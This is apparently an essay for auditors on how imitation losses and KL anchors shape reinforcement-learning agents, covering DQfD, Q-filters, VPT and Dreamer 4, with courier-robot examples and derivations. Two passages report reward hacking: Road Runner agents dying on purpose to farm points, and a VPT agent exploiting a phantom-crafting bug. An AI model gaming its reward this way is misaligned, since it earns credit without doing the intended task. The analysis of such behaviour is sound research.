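In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, neither imitation nor reward achieves much without the other. In Private Eye, imitation alone does as well as both together. In Video Pinball, the agent without demonstrations scores five times as much as DQfD. The margin loss may have held DQfD back there, but the two agents also differ in pretraining, L2 regularisation and the permanent demonstrations, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

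Hester and colleagues removed losses one at a time, but only in Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step TD loss lowered the initial scores nearly as much. They also compared DQfD with three earlier methods on the same demonstrations, and DQfD outscored all three. Of those three, the two with no supervised loss did much worse than the one that used a standard classification loss in place of the margin loss.

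These tests are good evidence that an imitation loss helps in those two games. But Hester and colleagues chose both games from those in which DQfD had set records, where one would not expect the margin loss to do harm. The tests also measure only the score, not whether the margin loss made the agent's play more like the person's, which an auditor would want to know.

Reward can overcome the demonstrations, as in Road Runner, a game where the player controls a bird that eats seed and flees a coyote. According to *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight during training, agents usually get their high scores in this game by learning to die on purpose at a precise moment. This makes them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than they would on the second. A human player would not get stuck in this strategy.

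DQfD's demonstrations of this game all came from humans, and the best scored 20,200. DQfD still reached about 50,200, and after 36 million steps it matched the agent trained without demonstrations. Hester and colleagues do not describe how it played, so the score only suggests that it found the exploit.

The worked example helps explain why the demonstrations might not have prevented this. Road Runner had the fewest demonstrations of any game, 5,574 transitions, and the margin loss acts directly only in the situations they contain. An agent about to die in an unusual way is probably no longer in one of those situations. Even where the demonstrations apply, the exploit may earn so much more reward that the margin loss cannot make the agent prefer the demonstrated action. An auditor should not assume that human demonstrations keep an agent from exploiting its reward just because no human demonstrated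 the exploit.

### When the demonstrator is wrong

The margin loss treats every demonstrated action as the right one. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of this in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, using a small grid with two routes to a goal and demonstrating only the longer one. DQfD still took the longer route after training in the grid, while their own method, which has no imitation loss, switched to the shorter one. This agrees with the worked example. The goal was worth 1, and with a discount factor of 0.99 even ten extra steps would reduce its value by less than 0.1, a difference the margin loss can easily reverse.

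Gao and colleagues then corrupted demonstrations in a racing game. A trained agent drove the car, but in 30%, 50% or 80% of the data it took the action it rated worst, and these mistakes affected the rest of the drive. At 30%, the corruption hurt behaviour cloning most and DQfD heavily, while the method without an imitation loss held up well. The results at 50% and 80% were similar. They published these scores only as curves, so the ranking is more reliable than an exact estimate of the damage.

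The result was similar with real human data. Three non-expert players each drove for three hours, producing about 150,000 transitions. DQfD was ahead at first, but Gao and colleagues' method soon overtook it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the imitation loss does harm when demonstrations are imperfect, but elsewhere they say that DQfD overfitted, which is a different explanation.

Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, used a harsher test. Their agent could move left or right for 50 steps, and a single demonstration always went right. When the far right held a treasure with a reward of 1, DQfD found it after one training episode. When it held a bomb with a reward of −1, the same loss led to what Che and colleagues call "catastrophic performance". Avoiding the bomb is worth about 1 more than hitting it, which is twice the limit in the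 worked example. DQfD probably tried the alternative too rarely for its own experience to correct the values.

Che and colleagues replace the margin loss with a correction that raises the value of the demonstrated action and lowers the values of the others. The correction shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of times the agent has tried the action. Their agent learned to avoid the bomb, though the misleading demonstration slowed it down.

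Che and colleagues' method had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, with one human demonstration per game. In Freeway, DQfD did worse than an agent without a demonstration (28.2 against 30.4). In Video Pinball, DQfD averaged 17,235 against 8,619 for the agent without one, the reverse of what Hester and colleagues found. Che and colleagues used fewer demonstrations, shorter training and a different exploration method, and scores varied widely across their three runs. Whether demonstrations raise or lower a score can therefore depend on the rest of the training setup.

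### Letting the learned values decide when to imitate

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) uses two networks to control a simulated robot arm, whose movements vary continuously. The *critic* estimates action values, and the *actor* is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. An imitation loss penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and the demonstrator's. Unlike DQfD's margin loss, it acts only on the actor. The critic learns from demonstrations only through their rewards and outcomes, so no term raises an action's value just because the demonstrator took it. An auditor can therefore trust this critic's values further than DQfD's as a measure of reward.

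By itself, this loss prevents the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations because, as Nair and colleagues put it, "the actor is always tied back to the demonstrations". For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses its speed a, and the value of that choice is −(a − 6)², which is highest at 6 km/h. In the demonstrations, couriers drove at 4 km/h, so the imitation loss is (a − 4)². If the value and the imitation loss have equal weight, the robot settles at 5 km/h, and more training doesn't change that.

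To solve this, Nair and colleagues added a *Q-filter*. It applies the imitation loss to a demonstration only if the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the actor's current choice:

L = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² × 1[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))]

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a robot starts at 1 km/h, its speed has a value of −25 and the couriers' speed has a value of −4, so the filter keeps the imitation loss on and the robot learns to imitate them. Once it passes 4 km/h, its own speed has the higher value, so the filter switches the loss off and the robot continues to 6 km/h.

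The combination stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, even though the robot earned a reward only when every block was in place. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 1%, and so did reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy. In the second case, the untrained critic guided the actor so poorly that its updates ruined the cloned weights almost at once. A cloned checkpoint listed in an inventory may therefore have contributed nothing to the final agent.

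Nair and colleagues also tested their method with each part removed. With four blocks and a reward for each block placed, the agent without the imitation loss learned to stack one more block and then stopped. Trying for the next block risked knocking over the tower, and the imitation loss made the agent continue. Removing the Q-filter slowed learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers. The evidence on the taller towers is thin because they could do only two training runs for four and five blocks and one for six.

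Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, point out two weaknesses of the Q-filter. It relies on a single estimate of each value, which may be far off early in training, and it switches imitation fully on or off however close the two values are. Their method trains several critics and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. In one version, the weight on imitation is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better.

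If the critics' average estimates are 2.0 for the demonstrated action and 2.3 for the agent's own choice, the Q-filter gives imitation a weight of 0. Zhu and colleagues' weight is 0.24 if each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, and it falls to about 0.02 once training reduces that deviation to 0.1. A second version of their weight increases with the size of the demonstrated action's advantage and is zero when that action has the lower average estimate.

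The second version picked up and placed a block in 89% of attempts, compared with 61% for the Q-filter and 8% without demonstrations. It stacked two blocks in 92% of attempts, compared with 5% for the Q-filter. However, Nair and colleagues' own agent had stacked two blocks in 99% of attempts, so the 5% may be due to the length of training or the implementation as much as to the filter. When a simulated hand had to rotate a block, a Q-filter that averaged several critics did about as well as the new method (86% compared with 83%).

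### Limiting or dropping the permanent penalty

Some newer methods remove the imitation term from the last stage of training. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training is divided into blocks of steps, and an existing controller, the expert, acts in a fraction λ of them. The learner imitates the expert on those blocks and learns from the reward on the blocks it controls itself. Training adjusts λ to maximise the total reward minus a penalty for using the expert. The penalty means λ can fall to zero, which removes the imitation term. Without it, λ would stop falling once the learner matched the expert, because both would then get the same reward.

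Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, keep a permanent limit but drop the penalty within it. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks, starting with 20 successful demonstrations of each and letting a person take over when the robot went wrong. They used the human actions to learn a region of similar actions for each situation, which they call a fence. Inside the fence, the robot follows its learned values, with no penalty for departing from the human's choice. Outside it, a formula replaces the learned value of an action. The new value is always lower than that of a reference action learned from successful human examples, and it falls further as the distance from that reference action grows. An auditor who inspected the values outside the fence would see what look like estimates of reward but are set by a rule about human behaviour.

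To test whether the penalty itself was the problem, they restored it inside the fence for a task of routing two cables. After about 70 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts when trained without the penalty and 45% when trained with it.

The difference is large, but each figure comes from a single training run. The penalty pulled the agent towards a reference policy that succeeded in 65% of attempts, so that pull can't fully explain a rate of 45%. The two signals may have interfered with each other, or the low rate may be due to chance. The fence can also hurt performance. In a gear-assembly task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the average length of an attempt.

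Imitation used only for pretraining also affects what an agent learns later. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cloned policy can leave out actions that reinforcement learning will later need. Suppose a courier uses a footbridge on one trip in 50. If 20 trips are recorded, there is a 67% chance that none of them uses the footbridge. In that case, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies will give the footbridge a probability of zero, and a robot that explores only by following that policy will never discover how much reward the footbridge earns.

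Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with too few demonstrations, this can prevent later training from even matching the demonstrator. They propose a policy that varies its actions more where it has seen few examples, which made later training more efficient in simulation and on real robots. An auditor who finds an action missing from the final policy therefore can't conclude that the reward discouraged it, because the agent may never have tried it.

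### Good conduct that the reward omits

Most of these remedies treat a conflict between the demonstrator and the reward as the demonstrator's mistake. That is often right, as with the bomb, but sometimes the reward is incomplete. Suppose the couriers drive at 4 km/h past a school because children are coming out, and the reward doesn't account for children. The robot's learned value is still highest at 6 km/h. The Q-filter uses only the learned values, which are the same outside the school as on an empty street where the couriers were merely slow, so it switches off imitation in both places.

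The filter preserves demonstrated skill, which earns reward, and discards both errors and norms that lower reward. It also gives little protection to a convention that has no effect on reward. If Mill Street and Canal Street have equal values, the filter's condition fails, so the imitation loss is off. The robot may still take the couriers' street because it learned to do so before it became competent and nothing has changed that habit since. If it drifted, though, nothing would bring it back.

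Testing an early checkpoint can mislead an auditor. Early in training, the robot drives badly, so the demonstrated actions have higher values than its own, and the filter lets it imitate nearly all of them, including slowing down at the school. As the robot improves, the filter rejects more demonstrations, and the slowing can disappear. The auditor would then have found a norm that the final agent lacks.

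Better value estimates do not help with this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the value estimates converge to the true optimum and their uncertainty vanishes, the weight on any demonstrated action that is worse than the best one falls to zero. They reasonably present this as protection against bad demonstrations. But "worse" here means worse according to the reward, so if following a norm reduces reward, the weight on demonstrated actions that follow it also falls to zero, whereas a noisier critic might have preserved the norm for longer.

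Luo and colleagues' fence is a partial exception. If couriers always pass the school at about 4 km/h, then 6 km/h lies outside the region learned from their actions, and the robot will avoid that speed however much reward it would bring. The fence can preserve a norm as a limit, but within that limit the robot will still tend towards the fastest speed allowed.

Sometimes the persistent pull that these methods try to weaken is the reason to use an imitation loss. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses DQfD's margin loss to teach preferences that an incomplete reward leaves out. A person watches short stretches of the agent's behaviour and supplies a better action where one is needed. In a highway simulator, the only reward was −1 for a crash. With 500 corrections from real people, the car learned to overtake and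 drive fast, which the researchers could never get it to do with that reward alone.

A Q-filter would probably have rejected many of those corrections, since overtaking earns no reward and risks a crash. The trained car crashed in 22% of its drives, so the method did not fully succeed even on the one thing the reward measured. A car trained by behaviour cloning on the same corrections crashed in 41%.

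In the game Pong, the same method produced an agent that hit the ball with more of its paddle, as people do, while an agent trained on reward tended to use the corner. This difference doesn't affect the score, so it is a small but clear example of a style that came from people. In simulated tests, a version of DQfD adapted to the same corrections did about as well as this method on the highway task and somewhat worse on the harder Atari games.

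*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also corrects flawed demonstrations, but without using the reward. It assumes that a person's examples are noisy versions of a simple underlying policy, and adjusts each demonstrated action within a set distance until the examples fit together more consistently. It learned better policies from 20 real teachers than existing imitation methods did. Because it never compares actions by reward, it should preserve a norm that the couriers follow consistently, but also an error that they make consistently. It might also remove a rare exception, such as slowing down for the few minutes when children are about.

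When a demonstration and the reward disagree, someone who knows the task has to decide which is wrong, and a Q-filter can help find these cases. At the end of training, engineers could list the demonstrated actions that the filter rejects, starting with those whose learned values differ most from those of the agent's own actions. A courier could review a sample and say which were mistakes, which were habits, and which had a good reason that the reward omits. The engineers could then add the missing reasons to the reward, or exempt those demonstrations from the filter.

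## Measuring how strong the pull of imitation is and how long it lasts: VPT

A Q-filter switches imitation off when the agent's own action has a higher learned value than the demonstrated one. Engineers can also weaken imitation on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent has learned. OpenAI did this in 2022 with VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. Newer agents have overtaken VPT in several ways, but OpenAI published VPT's schedule, so an auditor can calculate how strong the imitation term was at any point in training.

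### From videos to a policy

Behaviour cloning needs a record of the keys the player pressed, but most Minecraft videos show only the screen. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, whose keypresses and mouse movements they had recorded. Inferring an action from its result is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a block cracks over the next few frames, for example, the player was probably holding down the attack button.

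The rest of the training had three stages:

1. **General cloning.** The researchers collected 270,000 hours of video from the web, kept about 70,000, and used the inverse dynamics model to label them with actions. They then trained a policy to predict those actions from the current and earlier frames only. The result is the general model.
2. **Early-game cloning.** They trained the general model further on about 3,000 hours of the same videos. These were the first five minutes of videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1".
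3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, with a KL anchor to the cloned policy.

The policy copies the labels, so any mistakes in them become part of the demonstrations. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of keypresses right on contractor play it had not trained on. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn that overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions. If players press a key in 1% of frames, a model that never predicts that key is still right about it in 99% of frames. If an agent never uses a rare command, an auditor should therefore check the labels before concluding that the players avoided it or the reward discouraged it.

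### Human expectations in the reward

OpenAI wanted the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, which usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item it obtained along the way, up to a limit.

| Items | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestones | 1 for each full set |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 each |
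| 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 for each full set |
| 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots | 4 for each full set |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamonds | 2.67 each, no limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 each, no limit |

Baker and colleagues set these quantities by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and estimating what a human player might gather. They rewarded up to eight logs because a player might want spare wood, although five are enough to make everything on the list. They added torches because light improves visibility and keeps enemies from appearing.

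The agent's behaviour did not match all of these expectations. It rarely collected the extra logs, placed the torches or burned coal as fuel. The rewards may partly explain this, since three spare logs earn only 0.375 in total and placing a torch earns nothing.

The list contains human knowledge, but it is not imitation by the test used for AlphaStar, because its values would stay the same if the engineers used different videos. An agent trained on this reward without any videos would still receive some human guidance.

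However, the reward gives the agent almost no guidance over long stretches of the game. The agent takes 20 actions per second, and its discount factor is 0.999. Players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Over 10,000 actions, discounting reduces a diamond's reward from 2.67 to about 0.0001.

The reward can also favour a short-sighted choice. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs a table to make its next pickaxe. The trained agent returned to tables it had placed, as a human player would, though OpenAI did not test whether this habit came from the videos.

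### Reading the anchor schedule

Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus like AlphaStar's, which makes all actions equally likely when none seems better. This kind of exploration is hopeless in Minecraft, where an agent facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to collect one log. A policy that presses the button half the time has about one chance in 10¹⁸ of holding it that long.

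Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, so that an agent with no reason to prefer any action would act like a human player. The penalty is KL(reference‖policy) times a coefficient that starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration, so after k iterations the coefficient is 0.2 × 0.9995ᵏ.

| Iteration | Coefficient | Share of starting value |
|---|---|---|
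| 0 | 0.200 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.074 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.045 | 22% |
| 4,000 | 0.027 | 13.5% |

The run lasted roughly 4,000 iterations, but the coefficient would have needed about 9,200 to fall to 1% of its starting value, so the anchor was still active when training ended. Baker and colleagues write that the decay guarantees that the policy can eventually maximise the reward, however far that takes it from the reference, but this holds only if training continues long enough.

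An auditor can't learn this from the starting value and the decay factor alone, because it also depends on the length of the run and how often the code applies the factor. Each of VPT's iterations contained 48 batches. If the code had applied the factor after every batch, the coefficient would have fallen below 1% of its starting value within 200 iterations, and the anchor would have had almost no effect for most of the run.

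The auditor also has to identify which KL penalty is the imitation term. VPT's reinforcement learning algorithm has a second KL penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0, which keeps the policy from changing while the algorithm improves its value estimates. This second penalty is not an imitation term, because it compares the agent with its own recent policy rather than with the human clone.

The delivery robot can show what these coefficients mean. Suppose its reference policy takes Canal Street 10% of the time, but Canal Street now earns 0.1 more than Mill Street. The robot maximises its expected reward minus the coefficient times KL(reference‖policy). If p is its probability of taking Canal Street, the best p satisfies

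0.1 + c × (0.1/p − 0.9/(1 − p)) = 0,

where c is the coefficient. With VPT's starting coefficient of 0.2, the robot takes Canal Street 17% of the time. With the final coefficient of 0.027, it does so 76% of the time, and without an anchor it always does.

If both streets earn the same reward, the best probability is 10% for any coefficient above zero. A weak anchor can therefore be outweighed by a clear difference in reward and still determine what the agent does where rewards are equal. VPT's long search for a diamond is close to the equal-reward case. An auditor can't assume that an anchor at 13.5% of its original strength has 13.5% of its original influence on behaviour.

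The coefficient can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. If the robot's engineers multiplied every reward by ten, the same coefficient would restrain the robot a tenth as strongly. OpenAI rescaled the targets for VPT's value estimates during training, so 0.027 can't be compared directly with the rewards in the table of items. The logged size of the penalty would be a better guide, especially if the logs separate the stages of the game.

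### What the comparisons establish

Baker and colleagues compared four ways of training on the diamond pickaxe task.

| Starting policy | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No, entropy bonus instead | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| General model | Yes | Reward near 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Yes | Reward near 25; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
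| Early-game model | No | Stalled after about 100,000 games |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, but they made a diamond pickaxe in 12%, far more often than the agent.

The agent without an anchor learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which its starting policy could already get. These items are worth at most 4 points of reward in total, so removing the anchor seems to have lowered the reward by about 20 points.

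However, the two runs also differed in learning rate, which was 0.000003 without the anchor and 0.00002 with it. OpenAI tried five rates for the run without the anchor and chose the best, because at the usual rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. Since both the anchor and the learning rate changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the anchor made the higher rate usable by preventing large, sudden changes to the policy early in training. If so, some of those 20 points came from steadier training rather than from what the human players knew. Engineers could test this by replacing the reference with a regularly updated copy of the agent, which would also prevent sudden changes but wouldn't keep pulling the agent back towards human play. If that agent learned to make iron pickaxes, steadier training would be the better explanation.

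Baker and colleagues' main explanation is forgetting. While the agent learns to chop wood, updates to its network damage skills it isn't using yet, such as making a pickaxe, so those skills are gone by the time they could earn a reward.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found good evidence that this happens in other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, they started with an agent that could play from the seventh room onwards and trained it on the whole game. Its success in the seventh room fell considerably while it was still learning the earlier rooms. In the dungeon game NetHack, they started with a policy that was cloned from a scripted bot and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy worse, but adding a penalty of the same form as VPT's raised its score above 10,000.

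The same experiments show a limit of such anchors. The NetHack penalty was computed only on situations the agent reached in its own play, and it did not reliably preserve the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. A penalty computed on the bot's recorded games preserved that skill better, because it kept training the agent on the puzzle. An auditor should therefore ask both how strong an anchor was and which situations it was computed on.

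Each of VPT's results comes from a single training run. The run that produced the best agent took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, so repeating it would have been expensive. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs, but neither of the two works they cite is about reinforcement learning. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between random weights and a cloned policy, but it could more easily explain some of the gap between 13 and 25, much of which depends on whether the agent discovered how to smelt iron.

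### A reward bug that only one agent exploited

A newer account complicates the comparison between the general and early-game models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' stories of unexpected AI behaviour, including one about VPT. Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and the VPT paper. According to this account, the agent that started from the general model found a bug. If it clicked an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory although the agent hadn't crafted it. The agent couldn't use the item, but the reward code counted it.

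The agent that started from the early-game model did not do this. The VPT researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason the other agent failed to progress. If they were right, the early-game videos raised the reward partly by steering the agent away from a bug.

Dharna and colleagues write that the exploiting agent had no real crafting table and so could not make even a wooden pickaxe. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which the agent from the general model mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. The two accounts may describe different runs or different stages of training.

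Dharna and colleagues suggest that the early-game agent avoids the exploit because it often crafts real items and so learns that it can't make anything else from phantom ones. If so, imitation first led the agent to craft properly, and the reward for later items then kept it doing so. This matters to an auditor because the exploit might not appear if engineers removed the anchor near the end of training, and they could wrongly conclude that imitation had never prevented it. To find out, they would have to change the demonstrations from the start.

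### How choices about recordings became behaviour

The choice of early-game videos was not obvious in advance. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also had contractors record about 420 hours of themselves building a simple house in the game. After cloning on these recordings, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as the general model and began to make stone tools. Cloning on the early-game videos produced only 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general model and no new skills.

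In preliminary reinforcement learning runs, the house-building model was ahead at first. But after 800,000 games the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron, so OpenAI used the early-game model in the main experiments. Performance before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to performance afterwards. Choosing the model this way also let the reward influence which human behaviour the final agent copied, much as AlphaStar's filter for won games did.

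Filtering also changed how often the agent paused. Human players pressed nothing and kept the mouse still in 35% of frames, while early versions of the clone often did this in over 95%. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game agent from ByteDance, offers a likely reason. More than 90% of the actions in its recordings repeat the previous one, so a policy can predict most actions correctly by repeating the last one, and an agent that acts this way may stop and never start again.

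OpenAI removed the frames in which players took no action, and the clone crafted more. OpenAI later found that removing only runs of three or more such frames worked slightly better, but it had already trained its largest models. The timing of those models' actions therefore reflects how OpenAI filtered the frames as well as the players' habits.

The design of the network's output also caused pauses. One version decided separately whether to press each key, and it still paused often, although its training data contained no pauses. For example, suppose players always press exactly two of 20 keys. A network that presses each key independently with a probability of 10% matches the average for every key, but it presses nothing in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of frames. OpenAI therefore switched to an output that chooses most keys together. An auditor who found the pauses might have wrongly blamed the players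 or the reward.

Later teams have handled pauses in different ways:

- *Game-TARS* criticises OpenAI's filter because players sometimes need to wait. Its own method keeps repeated actions but halves the weight of each further repetition, so even a long wait counts for less than two ordinary actions.
- Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, kept only segments in which the player was active at least half the time, which left 55% of their data.
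- *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind deliberately included pauses in some of its training examples, so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task.

Filtering demonstrations can also remove examples of a norm. OpenAI rejected videos with "multiplayer" in their title or description, so its recordings probably show little of how players treat one another's buildings. If VPT damaged other people's houses on a shared server, that wouldn't show that its demonstrators were inconsiderate, since most of them may have been playing alone.

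### Game agents since VPT

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, an agent that learned to find diamonds from scratch, without human data, in an easier version of the task. Dreamer 3 could craft items with single commands instead of dragging them around a menu with the mouse, and it did not have to hold a key down for as long to break a block. VPT's failure from random weights therefore shows how much human data helps an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, but it does not show that the task is impossible without that data.

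Its successor, Dreamer 4, combines imitation and reward differently. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used only OpenAI's 2,541 hours of contractor recordings to clone a policy and train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the game will show after each action. They then ran reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model, so the agent never practised in the real game.

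In one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. VPT's early-game clone, before reinforcement learning, rarely got further than making sticks. VPT's final agent found diamonds much more often than Dreamer 4, but only after more than a million games of practice. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's clone, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. VPT trained on only about 70,000 of those hours, so the ratio is closer to 28.

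Like VPT, Dreamer 4 uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a frozen cloned policy, but it reverses the order of the two policies in the KL term and keeps the coefficient at 0.3. Its learning rule uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would therefore leave the balance between reward and imitation unchanged, so Dreamer 4's coefficient is easier to interpret than VPT's.

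Removing that anchor would still leave a lot of human influence. The world model learned how Minecraft works from human play, a second network learned to predict rewards from the same recordings, and each practice session starts from a recorded situation. If the contractors never visited part of the game, the world model may predict it badly, and the agent may learn to act on those errors. An auditor would have to include the simulated game among the routes by which demonstrations entered training.

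Magne and colleagues extended imitation to many games by training NitroGen on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They used videos that show the player's controller on the screen, which gave them the actions without an inverse dynamics model of each game. This choice also affected who the demonstrators were. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, were the first to use such displays widely, and all the videos come from 818 people. Training on them improved success on unfamiliar games by up to 52% in relative terms, compared with starting from scratch. NitroGen learned by behaviour cloning alone, so any speedrunning habits it has came from the data, not from a reward for speed.

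SIMA 2 applies reinforcement learning to a Gemini language model already trained mostly on human gameplay. According to *SIMA 2*, people suggested many of the tasks for this stage, and the developers found others by searching recordings of human play for moments when a player completed something. They then removed tasks that people could not finish in time. Human play therefore influenced which tasks the agent could earn rewards for, even though the reward depended only on success. The resulting agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor.

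Demonstrations can also affect an agent after training. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that takes a short gameplay video as its instruction. An auditor of such an agent would need the videos its users supply as well as its training videos.

The newest work relies less on human players. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that agents trained on many games often lose precision and reliability over long tasks, so more human video has not solved every problem. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) replaces new human recordings with scripted experts that play automatically generated games. These scripts are still demonstrators, and an agent can copy their habits and errors. But an auditor can read a script to see why it acted as it did, and can change one rule and retrain the agent to see what that rule contributed.

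## Splitting a policy into a part from the reference and a part from the reward

A KL anchor leaves an agent somewhere between its reference policy and the policy that earns the most reward. A formula gives the exact point and splits the log-probability of every action into a part from the reference and a part from the reward. An auditor may not be able to read the contribution of imitation directly from this split, because the formula requires the reference policy as well as the finished one, and the part that seems to come from the reward can also contain imitation.

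### The best policy under a KL anchor

Take a single decision, in which each action a has a known value Q(a). Write π for the agent's policy, π₀ for the reference policy and β for the strength of the anchor. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Let Z be the sum of π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) over all the actions, and define a new policy

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z.

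Substituting this definition into the objective and rearranging gives

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. Its logarithm is

log π*(a) = log π₀(a) + Q(a)/β − log Z.

The first term comes from the reference and the second from the reward. The third is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions.

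Suppose the city closes Mill Street, so a robot earns 0 for turning into it and 1 for taking Canal Street (ignoring discounting). The reference policy still takes Mill Street 90% of the time. The *log odds* of taking Canal Street are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to Mill Street's. The reference contributes log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. With β = 0.5, the reward contributes 1/0.5 = 2, so the total is −0.2 and the robot takes Canal Street 45% of the time. With β = 0.2, the reward contributes 5, so the total is 2.8 and the robot takes Canal Street 94% of the time.

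### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior using evidence to give a posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(Q/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. With β = 0.2, the evidence favours Canal Street by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which easily outweighs prior odds of 9 to 1 against it.

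Korbak and colleagues discuss language models, which developers often fine-tune with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. They treat a whole text as one action, so the single-decision formula applies directly. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward function were perfect.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target policy from reaching it through training. Suppose the robot with β = 0.2 still takes Mill Street on 30% of its trips, when the formula gives only 6%. The other 24 percentage points come from training that stopped early or went wrong, not from the balance the engineers chose between reward and imitation.

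### Reversing the order of the penalty

VPT's anchor uses the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π), which has a different solution. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derives it. Call the coefficient ρ. The only part of the penalty that depends on π is −ρ Σ π₀(a) log π(a), so training maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) + ρ Σ π₀(a) log π(a).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve this total. The slope for each action, Q(a) + ρπ₀(a)/π(a), must therefore be the same. If we call that common slope α, then

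π(a) = ρπ₀(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number above every Q(a) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the robot with ρ = 0.2, this means 0.18/α + 0.02/(α − 1) = 1, so α is 1.024. The robot takes the closed street 18% of the time, compared with 6% under the first order.

The table shows how often the robot still takes Mill Street at other coefficients.

| Coefficient | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
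|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.000002% | 4% |

Neither order is always the stronger anchor. As the coefficient falls, the habit fades exponentially under the first order but only about in proportion to the coefficient under the second. So a weak anchor of the second kind can preserve a habit that lowers the reward. At a coefficient of 0.05, a robot that passes 20 such corners a day would still turn into a closed street about once a day.

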